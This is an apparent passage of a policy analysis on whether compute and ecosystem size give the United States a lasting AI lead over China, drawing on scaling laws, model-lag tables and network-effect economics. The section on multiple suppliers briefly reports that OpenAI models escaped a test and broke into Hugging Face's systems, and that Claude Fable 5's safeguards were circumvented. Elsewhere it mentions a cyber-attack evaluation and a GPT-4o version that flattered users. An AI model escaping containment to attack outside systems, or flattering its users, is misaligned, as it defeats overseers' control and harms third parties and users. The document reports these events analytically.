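|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by chip designer, end of 2025 | Over 90% | Under about 5% | United States | Yes | Epoch AI, Stanford HAI |
| Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | United States | No | Epoch AI |
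| Revenue of leading developers, September 2026 | $105 billion (two companies) | $10.5 billion (six companies) | United States | Yes, about 91% of their combined revenue | China Money Network |
| Users of the most popular chatbot | 900 million a week | 380 million a month | United States | Unclear | Zhang (张) |
| Spending on OpenRouter, September 2026 | At most 70% | 30% | United States | No | 智通财经 |
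| Tokens on OpenRouter, September 2026 | At most 35% | 65% | China | No | 智通财经 |
| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 15.8% | 17.1% | China, narrowly | No | BestHub |
| Adoption by companies and the public | No common measure | No common measure | Unclear | Unclear | |

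## Whether more computing power gives a lasting lead in models

The first step in the Plan's argument is that more computing power leads to better models. America's lead is clearest in compute, where it has added about seven times as much as China since 2022. According to scaling laws, extra compute improves models but with diminishing returns, so seven times the compute does not make models seven times as good. Since early 2025, the best American models have been one to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the model and the test.

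### What a scaling law predicts

Before a training run, a developer decides how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens of text it will learn from. Each token takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter, so these two numbers determine how much compute the run needs. The usual measure of the result is the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of guessing among about seven equally likely tokens, and researchers call this number of tokens the model's perplexity.

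A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. The best-known example comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted the results to this equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

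L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the uncertainty in language itself, which no model can remove because most sentences could continue in several sensible ways. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, which more compute can lower. A and B set the size of the terms, and a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

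According to the same experiments, a developer with ten times the compute would do best to increase the parameters and the text about equally, so each grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. The parameter term then shrinks to 68% of its old value and the text term to 72%, which cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. For Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens that gave the formula its nickname, the equation gives a reducible loss of 0.25 and a total loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute would lower these to about 0.17 and 1.86. The next tenfold increase would remove about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so halving it takes about a hundred times the compute.

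Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published numbers were slightly wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and rounding had distorted one exponent. With their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%.

If one country always has ten times the compute of another and both use the same methods, scaling laws predict that its models' reducible loss, the part of their prediction error that more compute can reduce, will stay about 30% lower, so its lead will last but not grow. This prediction leaves out the extra ideas that researchers can try when they have more chips. It also doesn't measure how much a given fall in loss helps users, and some small falls have come with large gains in skill.

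Better methods can substitute for compute. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, but beat it on a wide range of tests because it trained on about five times as much text. An influential scaling law from 2020 had led developers to build models that were too large for their data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting this mistake was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and four times as much for one as large as Google's PaLM. Once the correction was published, developers in every country could use it for free.

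Developers also no longer usually aim for the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests, which takes more compute during training but less for every question the model answers. This approach appeals most to developers who are short of chips.

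### Reasoning and the 2026 fall in loss

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024, developers have put much more effort into the next stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way reason at length before they answer, so they need more compute each time someone uses them.

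Reasoning models have made large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. These scores resemble those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. GPT-5 scores 150 on that index. Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason.

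Epoch AI does not attribute the acceleration to reasoning alone, since developers scaled up reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer in the same few months. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. That measure uses unusual programming tasks and allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Progress since 2024 has been fastest on the kinds of work that developers trained for.

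All this seemed to make pretraining less important until OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published new data. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organization that tests AI models, analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

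This result calls for caution, partly because it rests on 13 models from one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, which may distort the earlier comparisons. He also read the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If so, OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training.

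On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed an ordinary explanation for the drop in *gw's Shortform*. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused compute took effect at once. If so, the slope is steep because of that backlog, and it will flatten. The data can't yet distinguish this from a lasting acceleration, but either way, the many people who believed in 2025 that pretraining had no room left to improve were wrong.

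*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

These changes give a country with more chips more ways to use them, in pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning for each answer. They also put late developers further behind. A developer six months late would have trailed by about 0.01 in loss at OpenAI's old rate, but would trail by nearly 0.08 at the new rate.

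### Why followers catch up

A follower can avoid some of the leader's spending by reading published research, starting from open weights, hiring the leader's staff, training on the leader's outputs or stealing the model. It also benefits from general improvements in efficiency.

Suppose more efficient methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. After one year, the follower can do what now takes three tenths of the leader's compute, and after two years, nine tenths. It reaches the leader's present level about a month later. If the follower also doubles its compute every year, it reaches that level in about 15 months.

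By then the leader will have advanced further. If both countries adopt the same improvements and add chips at the same rate, the follower stays two years behind indefinitely. To close the gap, it needs something extra, such as faster growth in compute, better methods of its own or direct help from the leader's work. The example shows why any particular achievement spreads quickly, but not that the leader will lose its lead.

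Tripling each year is a reasonable estimate for the past. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or slightly less than tripling each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a lower rate in a small experiment. They trained models on each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44 times in six years, a little less than doubling each year. At that rate, the follower in the example needs more than three and a half years.

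Patel and Han's runs used less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and some improvements help only large models. The value of the Chinchilla correction rose with model size, from 1.75 times to 4 times. A country with small training runs gains less from such a discovery than a country with large ones, even if both read the same paper. This is one of the better arguments that a lead in compute can persist.

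Open weights help followers more directly, because they deliver the finished model rather than just the recipe. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that the best versions modified by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests, with the greatest advantage among small models. They also found that after the American chip controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted toward compression, more efficient inference and other ways to use less compute. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers copied more LLM code projects to work on, and the increase was about twelve times the American one. The timing suggests that a chip shortage gives engineers a strong reason to look for efficiency, but it doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, because Chinese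 policy had favored open source since at least 2015.

Staff moves and theft are harder to measure. A researcher who changes employers brings knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Stealing a model's weights would be the most complete shortcut, because the thief would get the result of the whole training run as a set of files. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would have to steal again to get its successor.

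### Distillation

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the shortcut that most worries US officials. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and often its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This can save much money and experimentation, because good worked answers are expensive to collect from human experts. Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make small versions of their own large models. It is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

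On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and others of training on millions of exchanges with American models. China maintains that distillation is a standard technique, and its officials reportedly said so in talks with the United States in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

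The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better. Chinese developers need much less compute than the ratio of national totals suggests, and distillation cannot explain this unless their own training is also competent. American developers have access to the same answers, yet not all of them produce leading models. Still, a developer can only imitate a model it can access, so one that relied on distillation alone would always be behind.

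Distillation creates a problem for the Plan's strategy. An American company that sells its best model worldwide enlarges the American ecosystem, but it also gives rivals outputs to train their own models on. Keeping the model private would protect the company's lead but bring in no customers.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The gap used to be much wider. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first Chinese model in Epoch AI's list to reach that score was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which came out 18 months later, in September 2024.

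DeepSeek R1 then seemed to close the gap almost completely. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, with a score of 133. Less than four weeks later, R1, which added reasoning training to V3, scored 140. According to Jin and colleagues, the company used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The release showed that a developer with limited hardware could quickly reproduce the new reasoning methods.

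The table compares several Chinese models with American ones, using Epoch AI's scores and release dates. The last column gives the time since the first American model with at least the same score.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Best American model at the time | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
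| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The one-month lag for R1 understates how far behind Chinese models were. R1 scored three points below o1, and no Chinese model on the list matched o1's score until July 2025, seven months after o1's release. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the lag between about three and seven months. Between 2025 and mid-2026 the gap grew and shrank with each release, with no steady trend.

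Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, give similar results. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since the Plan called for such tests. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the American leaders. It then put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, almost exactly the lag implied by Epoch AI's scores. As a government agency, CAISI has an interest in finding a rival country's products inferior, so agreement with an independent group makes its estimate more credible. But by then DeepSeek was no longer the best Chinese developer, and Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind.

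Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, caused a second round of alarm. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general text ranking, it came ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at 40% lower cost. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, so Moonshot did not reach this level through efficiency alone.

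K3 did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI gave it a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It did break into the whole network in one of ten attempts, which only four closed models had done before. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

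The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain this uneven performance. American companies put safeguards on their public models that block many requests for attacks, so a rival training on the answers would collect plenty of examples of web design and few of hacking. This is plausible but unproven, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. Either way, the size of the gap depends on the skill. Even in hacking, the British institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten months in most of 2025, as reported in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

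Axios's headline was an overstatement even in July, because K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by five points on Epoch AI's index. American developers then released much stronger models. The Epoch Brief of November 11, 2026, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about 17 points above K3. Newer Chinese models will have closed part of that gap, but the American lead had clearly not vanished.

China's lag of four to nine months is short for a country with a seventh of America's compute. If efficiency triples each year and nothing else differs, a sevenfold disadvantage should mean a delay of about 21 months. The actual lag may be shorter partly because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, which makes a country's total compute a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. The growth of China's own compute, smuggled chips, open research and distillation probably also shorten the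 lag. The record supports the Plan's premise that more compute goes with better models, but the resulting lead has been months rather than years.

### AI that does AI research

The lead could become much more valuable if AI took over improving AI. A better model would then find better training methods, which would produce a still better model, and the first country to start this loop might pull away from everyone else. AI models already write a large part of the code at the leading companies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the skills useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

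When AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last. This is because each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If a company's first doubling takes 12 months and each later one needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Progress keeps accelerating, and a rival that started six months later falls further and further behind in capability. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress keeps slowing.

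Past efficiency gains may overstate how much efficiency can improve with a fixed number of chips, because some of them appeared only because training runs were getting bigger. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this objection but considers it minor. He guesses that companies measure their efficiency gains every few months, which is too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the result much. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question, but until they do, his conclusion rests on that guess.

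The more basic limit is hardware. An AI researcher has to test its ideas by training models, which requires chips. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips may only lengthen the queue of untested ideas. More chips require factories, data centers and power plants, which take years to build, so Arbel and Tokson expect hardware and electricity to set the eventual limit. This limit makes a runaway lead less likely, but it also strengthens the ordinary case for compute, because if experiments are the bottleneck, the country with the most chips can run the most of them. Over a longer period, the advantage would depend on which country can build power supply faster, and China is ahead in that.

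Evidence that the loop has already begun is ambiguous. Anthropic's models started improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited AI help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models had also doubled their rate of progress when the company adopted it in 2024, and AI agents were then too weak to help much. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be better evidence for the loop. The fall in its pretraining loss could be one, although gw's account of a backlog explains that without AI help.

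Even a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would not guarantee a permanent lead. The follower would also have AI systems doing research, perhaps using open-weight models only months behind the best, and discoveries made by AI can leak in the same ways as those made by people. The case for a lasting lead is strongest if the loop accelerates sharply and the leader keeps both its models and its methods secret, which would be a very different policy from selling American AI to the world.

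### The bet on language models

Some critics accept that compute matters for LLMs but question whether LLMs are the right thing to scale. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) warned that American companies had concentrated on LLMs at the expense of other approaches, and that the United States would be badly placed to change course if LLMs fell short of general intelligence. They argued that China was supporting a wider range of research, including systems modeled on the brain and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. They cited many leading Chinese scientists who doubted that LLMs alone could reach general intelligence.

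Results from 2026 are strong evidence against the view that LLMs were near their limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than before, and the top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. The proof makes it difficult to maintain a standard complaint about LLMs, that they reason poorly.

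Defenders of the criticism can point out that today's systems are no longer pure text predictors. Much of their reasoning ability comes from reinforcement learning, which has a separate history in AI, so the progress of 2026 partly supports the idea that text prediction alone was not enough. But American companies made that change within a few months, on the chips they already had. Graphics chips can train many kinds of neural network, so the country with the most chips would keep some of its advantage if another kind of network replaced the LLM. A successor that needed very different hardware, or far less compute, would threaten that advantage more.

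The two countries also differ less than critics imply. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are LLMs, and Chinese companies are competing hard to improve them. China's other programs are in addition to this work, and the most promising may be in robotics, where success in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine can handle unfamiliar objects in a kitchen. If useful AI depends on physical skill, China's factories and robots could give it data that American companies lack. The Plan's single recommendation on new approaches offers little protection against that outcome, although the focus on LLMs has succeeded so far.

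## When the largest ecosystem takes the whole market

A lead of a few months in AI models could still decide the race if the customers it attracts find it hard to leave. Economists have studied such markets since the 1980s, and their research is the best support for the Plan's idea that the largest ecosystem wins. But according to that research, this happens only under certain conditions, and AI chips come much closer to meeting them than AI models do.

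### How size attracts users

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the classic analysis. A telephone has a direct network effect, because every new subscriber is another person to call. A personal computer has an indirect one, because software companies write more programs for machines that sell well. Network effects in AI are also mostly indirect. One person's use of a chatbot does little for anyone else, but a popular chip attracts programmers, tools and trained staff.

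In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's value to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y members. Each new member adds to v, but less than the one before. Buyers must choose before they know how large each network will become, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects one seller to dominate, buyers will pay more for its product, and it will dominate.

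A complete monopoly requires a very strong network effect. When rival products don't work together, one seller can hold the whole market only if the value added by the network, v(A), is at least A, the most that anyone would pay for the product without a network, minus production costs. A telephone easily meets this condition because it is useless if nobody else has one, but an AI model can find a mistake in a program even if it has only one user. Even when the condition holds, all the sellers could instead split the market equally.

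The size of a network also depends on which products work together. Any record would play on any company's stereo, so all stereos formed one network, whereas quadraphonic records played only on matching equipment. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while companies with small ones want it. A company can build an adapter without the agreement from everyone that a common standard needs. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's.

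### Two ecosystems in numbers

A simpler version of the model shows when size beats quality. Suppose an ecosystem's value to a user is its quality plus b times its market share, where b measures how much the user benefits from other people using the same ecosystem. Ecosystem A has a quality of 10 and an 80% share. Ecosystem B has a quality of 12 and a 20% share.

| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Users prefer |
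|---|---|---|---|
| Strong network effect, b = 5 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 12 + 1 = 13 | A |
| Weak network effect, b = 1 | 10 + 0.8 = 10.8 | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2 | B |
| Strong network effect, but all software runs on both | 10 + 5 = 15 | 12 + 5 = 17 | B |

When b is 5, A keeps its users even though B is the better product. They would all gain by moving together, because with the whole market B would be worth 17 to each user and A only 15. But a user who moves alone gets 13 instead of 14, so nobody wants to move first.

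A keeps its users only while its share stays above 70%, where both ecosystems are worth 13.5. If its share fell to 65%, B would be worth slightly more than A, and each user who switched would give the others a stronger reason to follow, which economists call tipping. If b is below 2, even a 100% share would not make up for A's lower quality.

Switching costs can protect A even when network effects are weak. When b is 1, a user would gain 1.4 by moving to B, but one who would also lose 1.5 in time and retraining is locked in and will stay with A, even though B is better. New customers have nothing to switch from, so A would still lose market share as the market grew.

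The last row of the table shows the effect of multi-homing, which means using several competing products at once. If software companies write every program for both ecosystems, users get the full benefit of the software whichever they choose. Share then no longer affects the comparison, and B wins at any value of b. Users can also multi-home, keeping A for the few tasks that depend on its size and using B for the rest. A second subscription or a second version of a program costs money, so A's size still protects it where that cost is high.

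### How an early lead can become permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explained how luck can decide which technology takes a market. He had worked out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Every purchase improves the chosen technology for later buyers.

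Suppose technologies A and B compete for buyers who arrive one at a time and are equally likely to prefer either. Each buyer values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first people buy what they prefer, so A's lead rises or falls at random. Once either technology is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer the other one choose it, and its lead only grows. One of them is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after about 440 buyers on average, but nobody can predict which. If A starts ten buyers ahead, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%.

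This is the best economic argument for hurrying. A modest early effort could decide which technology wins the market, but once the market had locked in, a small subsidy to the loser would achieve nothing. The winner may not be the better technology. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched or beaten gasoline cars if engineers had put as much work into them, and that typists still use the QWERTY keyboard because an early typewriter needed it to stop its keys from jamming.

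Arthur also described cases in which rivals survive. If the improvements that come with use eventually run out, two technologies can share a market. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared one into the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Other economists doubt that harmful lock-in is common. Margolis and Stan Liebowitz argued that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that the theory attributes to networks. For instance, the owner of a better product can pay early customers to switch and recover the money later.

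Two of Arthur's assumptions fit AI models badly. He assumes that buyers choose once, but a company that pays for AI by the token can choose again every day. He also assumes that the technologies have no owners, but an AI developer that falls behind can cut its price. Arthur's model fits data centers better, because their buyers have to keep what they choose for years.

### Whether training costs create a natural monopoly

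Economies of scale can concentrate a market even without network effects. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have warned that AI may be a natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per customer for a company with 100 million customers, but $1 per customer for a company with a billion.

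The fullest reply, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), argues that fixed costs keep competitors out only when those costs are large relative to the market. By its rough figures, GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion a year running its models and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. A market that size leaves room for several companies to pay for their own training runs.

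Goldstein and Salib also argue that a follower can enter much more cheaply than a leader. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and DeepSeek later trained V3, a much stronger model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the lower figure leaves out DeepSeek's research, but they point out that others can now repeat the result without redoing that research. They imagine a 19th-century railroad in a world where the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A competitor that waited two years could build the same line for an eighth of the price, so the first company could not overcharge for long.

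The argument is convincing for models that are a few months old but weaker for the best ones. Goldstein and Salib count only about four companies at the frontier and attribute their losses mainly to spending on research and growth. But a company that must outdo its last model every few months has to keep up that spending, so it is a cost of staying at the frontier, and few companies can afford it.

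The market could still concentrate later. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) found fierce competition among model developers but also large economies of scale that may push the market toward fewer companies. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, points out that almost every dominant technology platform started in a crowded market that later shrank to one or two companies. But even if the frontier shrinks to two companies, customers could still have cheap alternatives as long as other developers stay only months behind.

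### Chips and CUDA

Nvidia has the strongest network effect in AI. In 2007 it released CUDA, a software platform that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculations. CUDA includes libraries of tuned routines for jobs such as multiplying the large tables of numbers inside a neural network. Programmers learned CUDA because researchers had Nvidia chips, and researchers bought Nvidia chips because the programs they needed ran on CUDA. This is the indirect network effect that Katz and Shapiro described for computers and software.

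Nvidia designs CUDA for its own chips only. A customer who moves to another company's chips may have to rewrite programs, find new bugs and tune everything again for speed. Nvidia's position fits the strong version of the example above, in which a rival has to be much better to win customers.

Several tools already weaken CUDA's hold. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls CUDA's routines on an Nvidia chip and other routines on a competitor's. AMD offers software that converts CUDA programs for its own chips. These tools get most programs running, but not always fast. AI systems that write code should make the remaining work easier, which may erode CUDA's advantage further.

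The largest customers can still afford to switch chips, because rewriting their software is mostly a one-time expense. If a company spends $10 billion a year on chips and a competitor's are 20% cheaper for the same work, switching saves it $2 billion a year, enough to pay thousands of engineers. A startup that spends $100,000 a year would save $20,000, less than one engineer's salary. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, which Goldstein and Salib cite as a challenge to what had been close to a monopoly. They call the chip market substantially more concentrated than the market for models, but decline to predict how it will develop, since AMD, Intel and Google are trying to enter while Nvidia's profit margins stay high.

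CUDA explains only part of Nvidia's lead, because Nvidia's hardware is also better than that of Huawei, its Chinese competitor. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of competition at each layer of the AI stack, Huawei's leading AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power. Many customers would therefore choose Nvidia even if all software ran equally well on both. Nvidia's position is strong today but less permanent than its market share suggests, because a competitor can catch up in hardware quality.

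### Cloud computing

Switching costs matter more than network effects for customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage. A bank gains little when a supermarket rents servers from the same cloud company. But once the bank has stored its records there, set up security rules and trained its staff, moving elsewhere could take years. Large customers often use two cloud companies to avoid depending on one, though keeping the same data with both is expensive.

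The cost of building data centers also limits the number of competitors. Rhodium Group found that American companies spent ten times as much on data centers as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Rhodium sees China's chip shortage as a chance for American companies to establish themselves abroad before Chinese ones can offer AI computing at scale. That would give them the kind of head start Arthur describes. His model fits this market fairly well, because a country that builds a large data center around one supplier's chips will use it for years.

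Control of the cloud could also affect competition in models. Korinek and Vipra examined the risk from vertical integration, where one company owns several layers of the stack. A cloud company could favor its own model or charge competing developers more for computing power. So far this has not shut competitors out of the market. Microsoft and other large technology companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, but Goldstein and Salib note that they don't own or control either outright, and that Microsoft has clashed with OpenAI as often as it has cooperated.

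### How interchangeable models are

Lock-in is hardest to achieve with models. A developer's program usually sends text to a model and receives text back, so replacing one model with another may take only a few changed lines and a round of testing. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make switching even easier because they work like Katz and Shapiro's adapters.

Developers have used this freedom. Graylin reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, and no AI company led for long. But these data cover people who can switch more easily than most, because Cursor lets them pick another model from a menu. A hospital, by contrast, may need new safety tests before it changes models.

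Rhodium Group found that many companies run several models at once. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI while its developers used far more tokens. Among other measures, it sent its engineers' requests to cheap Chinese models by default and divided large jobs between models, with an expensive one making the plan and cheaper ones carrying it out. This routing is an extreme form of multi-homing because software chooses a supplier separately for each task.

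Companies also have security reasons to keep a second supplier. In 2026, export rules forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all users days after its release, when someone found a way around its safeguards. OpenAI models also escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first asked commercial models for help in stopping the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A company committed to one supplier would not have had that alternative.

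Prices are further evidence of competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI's o3 initially cost $10 per million input tokens, while its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 at its August 2025 release. Some of this decline came from cheaper computing, and a monopolist might have passed on part of that saving. But a company without close competitors would have had little reason to launch a better product at an eighth of the old price.

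Arbel and Tokson conclude that AI products show few of the network effects that would keep an early leader on top. They cite the view that models are becoming a commodity and a memo by a senior Google engineer titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". They also acknowledge strong arguments on both sides and say developers might still gain a lasting advantage through speed, cost, skill or the ability to work unsupervised. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Marcus made a bleaker version of the argument in *China has all but caught up*, saying that without such an advantage, competitors multiply, prices collapse and nobody makes much profit.

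Customers on OpenRouter pay far more per token for Anthropic's models than for others, which contradicts the strongest form of this claim, that models are a true commodity. Models are easy to replace, but they differ in quality, and customers will pay for the difference. A developer with the best model can therefore earn a great deal, but only while its lead lasts.

### What could make customers stay

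The most common argument for a network effect in models is based on user data. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes a cycle in which customers' data helps a company improve its model, the better model attracts more customers, and outside developers then build applications for it, which attract still more customers. Rhodium Group also argues that American companies' large international audience gives them rich training data and lets them improve their products faster.

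Goldstein and Salib reply that user data matters much less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, so the scarce resource is well-designed problems for the models to practice on. They also cite OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users as a sign that too much training on people's preferences can make a model worse. They accept that user data could matter more again if models had to learn physical trades, perhaps by watching an electrician over video and directing the work.

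The evidence so far supports Goldstein and Salib. ChatGPT has had the largest audience since it appeared, so if user data were decisive, OpenAI should have kept the best model. Yet Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. The evidence is less clear for AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users. Records of where agents fail in real offices may be harder for a competitor to reproduce than chatbot conversations.

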